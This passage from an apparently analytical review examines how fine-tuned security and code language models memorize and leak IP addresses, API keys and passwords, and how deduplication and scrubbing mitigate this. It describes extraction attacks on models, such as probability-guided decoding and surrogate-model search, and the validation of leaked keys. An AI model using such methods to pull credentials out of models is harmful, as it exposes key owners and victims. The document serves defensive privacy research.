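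This control might not be enough for threat reports. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning can make a model reveal more of the personal data it memorized in pretraining. An increase after fine-tuning could therefore include addresses the model had already memorized in pretraining. To distinguish these from addresses memorized during fine-tuning, the Macquarie team could also have tested a second group of public reports of the same age that they left out of fine-tuning, or planted canaries, as Kapelinski and Kreutz did in scan records.

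The training method is another reason to suspect that the addresses came from pretraining. The team computed the loss only on the answers. In the second training set, each answer is just a technique label such as T1105, and any IP addresses are in the sentence before it. Fine-tuning therefore never directly trained the model to predict an address, yet the model output 12.15% of the addresses in its set, almost the same share as the other model. Text that appears only in the input can still affect the weights, as the Munich group's results for names suggest, but memory from pretraining seems at least as likely an explanation.

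In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and put a four-digit code in each planted answer. When the code was also in the input, the models could copy it, and they memorized very little even after many repetitions. When the researchers removed the code from the input, the models had to predict it from the surrounding context and could later recall it reliably.

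If the same holds for threat intelligence, a model trained to list the addresses in a report it is given would memorize few of them, but one trained to name a group's servers without the report would memorize many. Nobody seems to have tested this on threat reports.

The altered copies in the first training set probably increased true memorization. Changing a few words in a record may leave its IP addresses intact, and the model was trained on every copy 14 times. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that extraction increases with repetition in the training data. An organisation that trains on each report once or twice will therefore probably see less memorization than the Macquarie team did, unless its reports repeat one another.

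The OpenAI study suggests that memorization also depends on the rest of the training set. In one experiment, codes that appeared twice were detectable when other codes in the same run appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared only twice. A leakage rate measured on one collection of reports may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Some of the Macquarie team's choices would have led them to underestimate leakage. They removed sensitive strings from the prefixes, which gave the model less context. They counted only exact matches, so they excluded any address with even one wrong digit. They also used software to find addresses in the output, and they say such tools often miss addresses that analysts have defanged.

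### IP addresses from a model without fine-tuning

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile. Their software flagged 7.8 million IP addresses in the Pile, which they reduced to an estimated 4.4 million after checking a sample by hand. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before a known address and checked whether its most probable continuation was the full address.

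The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 18 of the 127 addresses in the sample (14.17%), and the one with 160 million completed 6 (4.72%). The rate rose with size up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models tied. The largest model got the first of an address's four numbers right 32% of the time and the last 20% of the time.

This test is stricter than the Macquarie team's in one respect, because the model had to produce the right address in the right place. However, it doesn't measure how many addresses the models could complete without having memorized them. Server logs often list neighbouring addresses, and after 198.51.100.21 and 198.51.100.22 the next one is easy to predict. Some addresses are also extremely common, such as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself. The researchers' published rules remove placeholder phone numbers but not placeholder IP addresses,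 so the sample may contain some of these common addresses.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured this effect in three multilingual models, using email addresses and phone numbers from the models' own pretraining data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained 85% of each phone number the model got right, often because the text had just given a nearly identical fax number, compared with 18% of each one it got wrong. The models could also complete details that were not in their training data when the prompt contained enough of them.

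The 14.17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 127 addresses, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 21%. The researchers drew that sample evenly from five kinds of text that are not equally common in the Pile, so multiplying the rate by 4.4 million would not give the number of addresses the model has memorized.

The study by Subramani and colleagues makes the missing control in *CTIGuardian* look more serious. A model about the size of Llama-2-7B completed about the same share of IP addresses without any fine-tuning. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Subramani and colleagues chose addresses that they knew were in the pretraining data, but their result shows that a model can reach a rate of 12% to 14% from pretraining alone.

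### Who is harmed when a model repeats an address?

The Macquarie team counts an attacker's server and a victim's computer the same way, but the consequences of a leak differ. Publishers want attackers' addresses to spread, so a model that repeats one correctly usually does no harm and may help a defender. The main risk is to innocent people, because attackers often work from hijacked machines and an internet provider may give an old address to a new customer. A defender who acts on a model's outdated answer could block the wrong person.

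Users can also be harmed if the model presents a malicious address as a legitimate one. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, describe a man who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency. The program sent his wallet's private key to a scam website, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The scammers had spread fake documentation for their service across several popular sites for programmers.

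The researchers then used live scam pages to write ordinary programming requests, which they gave to four models released in 2024. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious link. They collected 1,377 requests that had produced such links from all four models and tried them on seven models from 2025, which produced malicious links 12.9% to 47.3% of the time. These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected requests that worked on the earlier models.

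The eleven models were built for general use or coding, not security. Unlike fake documentation, a threat report describes the domain as malicious and usually defangs it. These protections can fail, because a developer may convert defanged addresses back to their normal form when preparing the data, and a model may output an address without the warning.

A victim's address is more dangerous in an attacker's hands, especially alongside the organisation's name and the software it runs. The Macquarie team had this kind of leak in mind, since the reports that organisations pool may list internal addresses, employees' emails and unpatched software versions. Their test strings all came from public reports, so the experiment disclosed nothing new, but the strings are poor substitutes for private ones. A company's private addresses are unlikely to be in a model's pretraining data, so the risk to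 the company depends almost entirely on what fine-tuning adds, which the experiment did not isolate. The experiment also did not test whether the model could connect an address to its owner.

### The missing test

No study published in 2026 appears to have extracted file hashes or attackers' domains from the memory of a security model. Several papers use "indicator extraction" to mean finding indicators in a document given to the model. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), for example, three models read reports of attack activity and returned between 363 and 461 of the 1,472 indicators in them. A model can do this without having memorized any indicators.

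File hashes would have been the best choice for the Macquarie team's experiment. The team mentions them as a typical indicator in threat intelligence but leaves them out of its five categories. No model could guess a complete SHA-256 hash, so a single match would have been better evidence of memorization than all ten port numbers. If the hash came from an unpublished report that the team had written, a match would also have shown that the model learned it in fine-tuning.

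## Do models give back working credentials?

Language models trained on code have repeatedly output real API keys from their training data. There is much less evidence that the keys still worked, because few researchers tried them. Lucky guesses weaken the results on IP addresses but hardly matter for keys. A Google API key contains 35 random characters from an alphabet of 64, or 210 bits of uncertainty, so if a model outputs an existing key, that key was almost certainly in its training data. It is harder to find out whether a string that looks like a key is real, and whether it still gives access to anything.

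### Keys from code completion models

In an early test, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, studied code completion tools, which suggest the next lines while a programmer types. They removed keys from GitHub files and had the tools fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 plausible keys, and Amazon CodeWhisperer produced 129. A string counted as plausible if it had the right format, looked random enough and contained no obvious patterns or common words.

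Huang and colleagues found 200 of the keys Copilot generated (7%) in public code on GitHub. They tried only a limited set of keys on the actual services. The only two they confirmed as valid were examples that Stripe publishes in its documentation for anyone to use.

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, studied five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their method, DESEC, uses the models' token probabilities, which anyone can read in an open model, to steer the output towards memorized keys. With DESEC, the models produced 1,076 real keys in total on 1,200 code files with the keys removed, from 95 for the smallest model to 358 for CodeLlama-13B. Huang and colleagues' method recovered 230 from the same models.

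A key counted as real if the service accepted it, or if it appeared on GitHub and was not just a usage example. The published totals combine the two groups, so they don't show how many keys worked. They also add up the results of five models, so a key that several models output is counted several times.

Most of the 1,076 could have done little harm even if they worked. The most common were Stripe test keys, which give access only to a practice system where no money moves. Most of the rest were Google API keys, which Google long told developers they could publish, and Tencent Cloud secret IDs. A secret ID only identifies an account and is useless without the matching secret key. The Slack addresses in the test let anyone who has one post messages into a company's chat, but the models gave back few of them.

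A smaller test on eight other types of key gives better evidence of the danger. The five models produced 1,139 plausible strings, of which 81 were real keys. Of those, 47 were live Stripe secret keys, which can give access to a business's payments. CodeLlama-13B produced about half of them. For five of the eight types, including GitHub access tokens, the models produced 645 plausible strings, none of them real. Whether a model gives back working credentials therefore depends heavily on the type, which a single total doesn't show.

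### How real keys differ from invented ones

Nie and colleagues compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all from the same model. When the model reproduced a memorized key, it gave the first few tokens low probabilities. The probabilities then rose quickly and stayed high, presumably because the opening characters were enough to identify the string. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 in each of 100 real Google keys. In invented keys they were scattered between 0 and 0.9 at that point, and some invented keys ended in a loop of repeated characters.

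Nie and colleagues used these differences to build a simple classifier. When it marked a token as part of a real key, it was right 90% of the time on the model that had supplied its training data, but only 47% of the time on DeepSeek-Coder. They attribute the lower figure to an example key from Tencent's documentation that DeepSeek-Coder had memorized. The model gave the example the same high probabilities as a real key, so high probabilities show that a string was memorized but not that it was ever secret. Amazon's published example key caused a similar problem, and Nie and colleagues think it explains why the models gave back so few real Amazon keys.

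### Which secrets models learn easily

Token probabilities during training can also indicate which strings a model is memorizing. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, collected 9,000 Java files from The Stack v2, a public code collection. Each file contained a key, password, username, email address, personal name or IP address. They fine-tuned six code models on 7,200 of the files for ten passes and recorded the probability each model assigned to the sensitive string after each pass.

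At least 66% of keys had an average probability below 0.1, meaning the models barely learned them, while about 13% had an average probability between 0.8 and 1. IP addresses were easier to learn, with fewer than 1% below 0.1. About half of the passwords and usernames were hard to learn.

Yang and colleagues then gave each model some of the code around each string and checked whether the string appeared in the output. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the six models.

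| Kind of string | Fewest recovered, of 1,200 | Most recovered, of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 5 (0.4%) | 74 (6.2%) |
| Passwords | 8 (0.7%) | 90 (7.5%) |
| IP addresses | 13 (1.1%) | 170 (14.2%) |
| Email addresses | 16 (1.3%) | 123 (10.3%) |
| Names | 26 (2.2%) | 131 (10.9%) |
| Usernames | 30 (2.5%) | 155 (12.9%) |

The study concludes that strings that are easy to learn are more likely to leak, and gives IP addresses as the main example. But IP addresses leaked most in only one of the six models, and usernames or names leaked most in the other five. A username may be easy to work out when the file mentions its author elsewhere, and the study did not measure how many strings the models could complete before fine-tuning. The files came from a collection that developers use for pretraining, so some models had probably seen them before fine-tuning.

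They also argue that the link is causal. After adjusting for features of the code such as its length and complexity, they estimate that a hard key was 45 percentage points less likely to leak than an easy one in one model, and 10 to 17 points less likely in the others. Some of these figures are doubtful because the published tables give identical results for two pairs of different models, which looks like a copying error.

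The conclusion is also close to true by definition. A string is "easy" if the model gives it a high probability during training, and a model that gives a string a high probability tends to output it. The result is still useful because a company fine-tuning a model on incident data could track the probability the model gives to known secrets during training and remove the ones it is learning, without waiting for an attack on the finished product.

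### Fine-tuning on keys that no model had seen

Controlled experiments remove doubt about where a model learned a key. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, created 100 keys for each of five services and never published them, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. They put each key into a different snippet of code that calls the service, then fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the snippets.

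They compared greedy decoding with their own method. Both need only the model's text output, which is all that customers of most commercial models can see. Their method trains a second model on the first model's answers, so most of the search happens on the attacker's own computer. Each cell below gives how many of 100 keys greedy decoding recovered, followed by the best result of their method. The last column gives the share of plausible strings from their method that were real keys.

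| Service | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3-8B | Real share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50, 57 | 37, 45 | 48, 54 | 23% |
| Google | 55, 62 | 51, 56 | 59, 65 | 24% |
| OpenRouter | 28, 45 | 36, 41 | 44, 51 | 8% |
| OpenAI | 4, 6 | 10, 13 | 14, 17 | 2% |
| Stripe (test keys) | 3, 5 | 16, 20 | 56, 60 | 5% |
| Average recovered | 28, 35 | 30, 35 | 44, 49 | |

The differences between services are much larger than the difference between the two methods. Zhao and colleagues don't explain them, but length is a likely reason, because one wrong character ruins a key. If a model gets each character right 98% of the time, it will complete a 35-character key, the length DeepSeek uses, about 49% of the time and a 108-character key about 11% of the time. OpenAI keys took about twice as long to generate as Google keys, which suggests they were longer.

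The three models trained on the same Stripe keys, but greedy decoding recovered 3 keys from one model and 56 from another, so key length cannot explain the difference. The way each model splits a key into tokens may matter, but the experiment did not test this. A leakage result measured on one model may not hold after a company switches to another.

These recovery rates are several times higher than those of Yang and colleagues, who recovered at most 6.2% of keys. Differences in set-up probably account for much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues trained on only 100 snippets per service and tested with inputs close to the training text. Yang and colleagues trained on thousands of different files and removed 50 tokens around each secret before testing. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many passes their training made over the snippets, which also affects memorization. Their results show that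 fine-tuning can make a model memorize random keys from a small specialised set, but the 28% recovery rate does not predict the rate for a real corpus.

### Three deployed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested three models already in use, Alibaba's Qwen3-27B, OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, giving each the same piece of code. In the examples they published, Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. They found a public match on GitHub for all six.

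For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try any of the six keys, so nobody knows whether they worked. The researchers also do not report how many attempts failed or how many other strings the models produced, so the leakage rate cannot be calculated.

The GitHub matches make it unlikely that the models invented the keys, but they do not show that the keys were secret. Programmers often put correctly formatted placeholders in sample code, and these would appear on GitHub too. Zhao and colleagues hid the middle of each key to protect the owners, so readers cannot check whether any were placeholders. The description of the test also does not rule out that a system searched the web while answering and found a key there instead of remembering it.

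A deeper problem with using GitHub as the check is that it can confirm only keys that are still public, and an attacker could find those there without the model. A memorized key adds the most risk when its owner has deleted it from public view without cancelling it, or when it was never public. Checking against GitHub would count such a key as invented. Nie and colleagues make a similar point about their own count of real keys, which they consider a lower bound.

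### Why most candidate keys are inventions

The code used to train a model contains many keys for the same service. These keys share a prefix, a length and a set of allowed characters, so the model learns the format. The remaining characters differ from key to key, so the model has to memorize each key separately. When the surrounding code needs a key, the model can nearly always produce the right format, but it has only sometimes memorized a real key that fits. Otherwise, it fills in the format with likely characters and produces a key that nobody has ever issued.

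About 7% of the plausible keys Copilot produced matched public code. In Nie and colleagues' test of eight credential types, 7% of plausible strings were real. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, between 2% and 24% were real, even though every model had trained on 100 real keys for the service and was tested on nearly the same code.

Filtering on the text alone does not help much, because an invented key can look as random as a real one. Zhao and colleagues added two filters that reject candidates with repetitive characters, and in one test this raised the share that were real from 6.2% to 6.9%. The probabilities that Nie and colleagues used are better for identifying real keys, but companies that sell access to a model usually hide them.

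An attacker can tell real keys from made-up ones by trying each one, as Demir and colleagues did with keys from websites. At the lowest share of real keys, about 2%, finding each real OpenAI key would take about 42 attempts, which a program can make quickly. Made-up keys therefore do little to protect real API keys. Made-up passwords offer more protection, since a password is useless without the account it belongs to, and many websites block a login after a few wrong attempts. But an attacker who can search GitHub or buy infostealer logs already has a more reliable supply of working credentials. Models would be most attractive to someone who wants the secrets of a particular organisation that trained on its private data.

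For auditors, a count of plausible strings can overstate the leak many times over. The model's developer can avoid this by comparing the output with the secrets in the training set, which requires no login attempts. Scoring known secrets directly, as in the exposure test, is better still, because a model may have stored a secret that a given extraction method misses. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the second method recovered an average of seven more keys from DeepSeek-Coder than greedy decoding did.

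An outside auditor usually has neither the training set nor the model's output probabilities. Searching GitHub for matches misses deleted keys, and trying candidates on live services means using other people's credentials. The cleanest solution is for the developer to plant fake credentials (canaries) in the training data and tell the auditor what they are. Any canary the model outputs must then have been memorized, and the test puts no real account at risk.

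### Password-guessing models

People who train models on breach dumps often want them to output real passwords. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023) describes a password model as an estimate of how people choose passwords, which can be used to decide what to guess first. Attackers use such models to recover scrambled passwords from a stolen database. Defenders use them in strength meters, which warn people signing up to a website if a model would guess their chosen password early.

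Human passwords are predictable because people choose strings they can remember. PassGPT, one of the best-known neural password models, has a similar design to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, but its developers trained it from scratch on leaked passwords. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) instead fine-tuned the published GPT-2, already trained on web text, on 9.5 million passwords from a 2009 leak at the company RockYou, a standard dataset in this field. They tested it on 2.4 million other passwords from the same leak.

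With 100 million guesses, PassGPT+ produced 22.53% of the test passwords and PassGPT produced 19.37%. With 100,000 guesses, Hashcat, a cracking program that applies hand-written rules to lists of words, was slightly ahead of both. Anand and colleagues also tested PassGPT+, without further training, on passwords from a 2020 leak, after removing those in the RockYou list. It kept 79% of its success rate, so many of the password patterns it had learned still applied eleven years later.

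The model produced about 537,000 of the test passwords, but it had not memorized them, because they were not in its training set. It imitated the way people construct passwords, as its developers intended. A real person's password in the output is therefore not evidence that the password was in the training data.

Anand and colleagues split the passwords between training and testing at random, so a model that had learned only general password habits should produce about the same share of each set. Based on the same figures, PassGPT+ would then produce about 2.1 million of the training passwords. Any large excess would be a fair estimate of what it had memorized. They report results only for the test passwords, so this comparison is still missing.

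Whether a password in a model's output shows memorization depends on how hard the password is to guess. A model could produce the invented password BlueKettle47 by combining a colour, an object and two digits. It would count as memorized only if the model gave it a much higher probability than similar passwords such as BlueKettle46 and RedKettle47, which is what an exposure score measures. If a password of ten random characters from a password manager appears in the output, the model memorized it. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ such strings, so 100 million random guesses would have about a one in 600 billion chance of including that one.

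A memorized password does little harm without its owner's name or address. Most password models train on lists of passwords alone, so they can't link a password to its owner. A language model fine-tuned on a whole breach dump is more dangerous because each address appears next to its password in the training text, and the model learns to produce one after the other. The PassGPT+ results don't measure how often such a model would output a correct pair.

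Pasquini and colleagues' model learns to use the email addresses of a website's users to predict what kinds of passwords they are likely to choose as a group. They also offer a version with differential privacy, but its guarantee covers the people whose addresses configure the model, not those whose leaked passwords it trained on.

A password strength meter that runs in the browser gives every visitor a copy of the model, which they can query without limit. This hardly matters if the model was trained on a list as widely copied as RockYou's. But Pasquini and colleagues note that administrators need leaks that resemble their own users' passwords, and that these are often available only on underground forums or for a fee. A published model that had memorized passwords from such a leak could reveal them to people who never had the leak.

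*When Intelligence Fails* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models are poor at guessing passwords and suggests that they need training on leaked passwords to become good at it. But *KAPG* (2025), which presents a method for adding outside knowledge to password models, points out that leaked lists contain few passwords built on facts about the wider world, so models trained only on these lists often miss them. A model that guesses such a password would therefore be more likely to have memorized it than a model that guesses a name followed by a year.

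### Malware samples

None of these extraction studies used malware, so they apply to models trained on malware samples only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for malicious source code and scripts, which contain credentials in much the same way as ordinary software. But many samples are compiled programs with encrypted settings, and a model could learn the credentials in those settings only if the developer decrypted them before training.

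Repetition could make a model more or less likely to return a working credential. If criminals send out thousands of nearly identical files with the same Telegram token, the token may appear thousands of times in the training data, and the model will probably memorize it unless the developer removes the copies. But many criminals buy the same malware and insert their own logins. The training data then contains the same code followed by many different tokens, and nothing in the code determines which one should come next. A model trained on one malware family might therefore invent tokens most of the time, or repeat the token of whichever criminal was most active. Zhao and colleagues' experiment differed from this case because every key had its own snippet.

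*Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) tested a membership inference attack on ordinary code models trained on Java. The attack's success depended on how much the attacker knew about the model, such as its architecture and pretraining data. Changing how the model chose its output reduced the risk.

The same attack on a malware model would expose the defenders more than the victims. A criminal who learned that a security company had trained on a sample would know that the company had found it, and could change the malware before using it again. A public scanning service can already reveal this for samples that people have uploaded to it, so attacking the model would reveal something new only for samples that the company had kept private, such as those from a customer's incident.

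## Does cleaning the data before training work?

Cleaning a training set makes a model less likely to repeat the secrets in it, but threat intelligence is unusually hard to clean. Developers mostly use deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text, and scrubbing, which detects sensitive strings and deletes or masks them. Developers of security models describe their deduplication in some detail but say much less about scrubbing.

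### How deduplication works

Repetition drives memorization, so developers try to train on each passage only once. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on shortening the text that models receive, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting exact repeats cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Repeats made up 6.7% of one widely used web dataset and 18.6% of a collection of news articles.

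*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) linked how often a model generates a passage to how often the passage appears in its training data. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, adds that how a model picks its next token also matters, and that some memorization remains even with little or no duplication.

Exact-substring matching, one of three common techniques, deletes any long run of tokens, for example 50 or more, that also occurs elsewhere in the corpus. To find these runs, the software can sort every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts identical runs next to each other.

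MinHash finds near-duplicate documents. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair this way would take too long, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. Instead, MinHash uses a hash function to turn each run into a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature that is quick to compare.

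Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicates in *PRIMUS*, a collection of security training data from the company Trend Micro, using runs of five words and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two documents as duplicates if all eight hash values matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 5% at 50% similarity, 77% at their target of 75%, and over 99.9% at 90%.

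A Bloom filter keeps a compact record of the runs of words that have already appeared. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each run, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1. To check whether a run is new, the software looks up its positions. If any bit is still 0, the run is new, and if all are 1, it has probably appeared before. With ten bits per run, about 1% of new runs are mistaken for repeats. The software drops a paragraph when enough of its runs appear to be repeats. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this method for Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model from Cisco.

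Suppose that a corpus already contains this invented sentence:

"The loader contacts 203.0.113.5 over port 443 and then deletes itself."

Sentences B and C come from two more reports. Sentence B is "The loader contacts 203.0.113.5 over port 443 and then removes itself." Sentence C is "Analysts saw the implant beacon to 203.0.113.5 every ten minutes." The table uses runs of three words to keep the example short.

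| Method | Sentence B | Sentence C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of 50 tokens or more | Kept, because the shared run is only nine words long | Kept |
| MinHash with 14 groups of eight | 7 of 11 distinct runs shared, so 64% similar, with a 32% chance of removal | No shared runs, kept |
| Bloom filter that drops text with 75% familiar runs | 7 of 9 runs familiar (78%), dropped | No familiar runs, kept |

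MinHash would be more likely to remove sentence B if it were part of a long document. Two 500-word reports that differ in one word share 491 of 501 distinct five-word runs, so MinHash is almost certain to flag them as near-duplicates. All three methods keep sentence C, even though it contains the same address.

Security text contains many copies that deduplication catches. Yu and colleagues selected 15.3 billion tokens of security text from FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and deduplication left 2.57 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text did clearly better on security questions than one trained on the same amount of text with duplicates. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) trained DarkBERT, a language model, on dark-web pages and found that deduplication removed 76% of the material about hacking but less than 10% in most other categories.

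### One indicator in many reports

If ten security companies investigate the same attack, they may publish ten differently worded reports that list the same server address. Deduplication keeps all ten because the documents differ, so the model sees the address ten times. The same flaw affects keys on the web. Many copies of the walkability key that Leon found in Common Crawl would remain if the pages around them differed.

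Repeating a sequence in training data increases memorization even when the copies differ slightly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted ten slightly different copies of a sequence into training data, then used membership inference to look for that sequence. The score is the chance of ranking a sequence from the training data above one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens changed in each copy. Four to eight changes per copy were enough to evade a filter that deletes shared runs of 50 tokens. *Merlin* estimates that a near-copy has about 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy, so ten near-copies would count as about eight exact ones.

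But in these experiments, most of the sequence stayed the same from copy to copy. Reports from different companies may share nothing except the address, so the model has to connect it to ten different contexts. The prompt probably determines whether that makes the address easier or harder to extract.

A developer could delete every repeat of the string itself, whatever text surrounds it. This is sensible for credentials, and the developer may as well delete the first copy too. For indicators, it would remove much of what defenders want the model to learn, since a server that appears in ten reports is probably more important than one that appears in only one. As a compromise, the developer could cap the number of times each indicator appears, but this requires software that can tell indicators and credentials apart.

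Deduplication suits breach dumps better. Each row has a simple structure, so software can put the rows in the same format and compare them directly. In the part of the "16 billion" leak that Hunt analysed, deduplication would reduce about eight rows per login to one.

Training can also bring back the repetition that deduplication removes. After deduplicating their corpus, Kassianik and colleagues deliberately repeated their best material on attackers' methods. Aghaei, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *SecureBERT 2.0*, removed near-copies partly to reduce memorization, then trained for 20 passes over the data. Their model learns by filling in hidden words, and each pass hid only 10% of the tokens, so it had to predict each token about twice on average, compared with 20 times for a model that learns to predict every next token.

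### Paraphrases

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite their security documents in many forms before training. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) generated about 1.19 million synthetic texts (936 million tokens) from 219,661 documents (64.7 million tokens). The texts included 233,828 paraphrases, as well as textbook chapters, questions with answers, and analyses. The model trained twice on about 5.4 new texts per document, so an address that survived in every version would appear about 11 times on average. Many versions will omit the address, especially the short question-and-answer pairs, but the paraphrases were meant to preserve technical meaning.

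Training on rewritten text raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a group of security tests, which gives developers a reason to do the rewriting. The model scored 57.6 without this training stage, 60.3 with paraphrases alone and 62.4 with all four kinds of text.

Researchers who want a model to memorize personal details use the same technique. *LACUNA* (2026), a test of methods for making models forget, required models that had thoroughly learned the details of invented people. Its training data described each person in several kinds of text and included question-and-answer pairs. A security company that rewrites incident reports this way could be teaching its model the victims' details just as thoroughly.

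Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text can "preserve or amplify" sensitive details from its source, and they plan to screen their data before releasing it. Their filter removes any training text that shares a run of 13 words with the evaluation tests. It is designed to catch test questions rather than secrets, and they note that it can miss paraphrases. A search that uses surrounding text to find repeated secrets would have the same weakness, so the safest time to remove a secret is before rewriting the source text.

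### Finding the strings to remove

Scrubbing tools look for the sensitive string itself. Four kinds are common, and each fails in its own way on threat intelligence.

| Tool | How it finds a string | What it tends to miss | What it removes by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Fixed format, such as four numbers separated by dots | Passwords and defanged addresses | Software versions such as 4.0.0.1 |
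| Entropy test | How random the characters look | Passwords that people made up | File hashes |
| Secret scanner | Patterns for particular services, nearby words such as "token", and sometimes a test login | Keys for services it has no rule for | Published example keys |
| Named-entity tool | A trained model that labels names of people, places and organisations | Names in raw logs, which have no sentences | Malware with a person-like name, such as Agent Tesla |

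An entropy test measures how evenly a string uses its characters. A character that makes up a share *p* of the string contributes −*p* log₂ *p* bits, and the test adds up these contributions. The invented password BlueKettle47 scores about 2.9 bits per character. A random string of 64 hexadecimal characters typically scores about 3.8 out of a possible 4, whether it is an encryption key or the SHA-256 hash of a virus. A rule that removes everything above 3 bits would delete both the key and the hash but keep the password.

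Secret scanners can use nearby words to tell hashes from keys. For example, "SHA-256:" before a string suggests a hash, and "secret =" suggests a key. But scanners may miss this clue when software extracts text from a table and separates the column heading from the values. A developer could also compare each candidate with published lists of malware hashes, keep the matches and mask the rest. This would protect most keys but also remove new hashes from private reports.

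Test logins reduce false alarms, but they require trying other people's credentials. They also leave credentials in the data that don't work but might still be valuable, such as an old password that its owner still uses on another site.

False alarms matter more in threat intelligence than in ordinary web text. Nearly all the strings that Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged on popular websites were useless, so a developer cleaning a general web crawl could delete them all with little loss. In an indicator feed, the false alarms would be the indicators themselves, and deleting them would remove the useful data.

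Cleaning tools can also miss strings they should remove. If a tool missed 1% of mentions at random, there would be a 15% chance that at least one copy of a key that appeared 16 times would stay in the data. In practice, tools tend to miss a whole format at once, so they would remove every copy of some keys and no copies of others.

Defanging causes many such misses. A rule for IP addresses looks for numbers separated only by dots, so it will skip 203[.]0[.]113[.]5. If a later step converts addresses back to their normal form, the model will train on addresses the scrubber missed. Developers should convert addresses before scrubbing.

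This conversion also destroys information that defanging carries. Analysts usually defang malicious addresses and may leave a victim's addresses in plain form. Where they do, a filter that removes only plain addresses would remove the victims' and keep the attackers', which is roughly what a developer wants. This filter is unreliable, though, because publishers' habits differ and raw logs contain no defanging. It is more dependable to remove addresses in the ranges reserved for internal networks, such as those beginning 192.168, since these can't identify an attacker's server on the public internet.

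### What DarkBERT's masks removed

Jin and colleagues published unusually clear rules for cleaning DarkBERT's training data. They replaced email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses and three kinds of cryptocurrency address with placeholders. They then masked every remaining string of 38 or more characters without a space, because these were mostly hashes, file names, code or noise.

The length rule removes SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes but leaves in MD5 hashes, which have only 32 characters. It catches Google API keys by one character, since they have 39 including the prefix, but misses the older 32-character Stripe secret keys. Nearly all passwords are too short for it. In the breach-dump line "j.doe@shop.example : BlueKettle47", the rules would mask the address and leave the password, which is of little use to an attacker without the address. If the line began with the username "j.doe" instead,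 both the username and the password would remain.

Masking did not make DarkBERT worse at the tasks Jin and colleagues tested. They trained one version on raw text and another on masked text. In sorting dark-web pages by activity, the raw-text version scored 94.25 and the masked-text version 94.29 on one dataset, and they scored 80.01 and 79.98 on another. But a model doesn't need to know any particular address to recognise a page about drugs or hacking, so these results are weak evidence of how masking would affect a model that has to recall indicators.

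### Replacing identifiers with keyed pseudonyms

Deleting an address from the data also removes the evidence that two attacks used the same server. Pseudonymization preserves such links by replacing each identifier with the same substitute everywhere it appears. HMAC, a standard method that combines a hash function with a secret key, can produce the substitutes.

1. The organisation generates a long random key and stores it away from the training data and the model.
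2. Software finds each identifier and puts it in a standard form, so that 203[.]0[.]113[.]5 and 203.0.113.5 become the same string.
3. It computes the HMAC of that string under the key, which gives a number that looks random.
4. It shortens the number and adds a label for the type, giving a pseudonym such as IP-7c1e90ab.
5. It replaces every mention of the address in the corpus with that pseudonym.

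For a key *K*, a message *m* and a hash function *H*, the formula is

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ *m*))

where *a* and *b* are fixed, public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Hashing twice prevents an attacker who has seen one result from computing valid results for longer messages.

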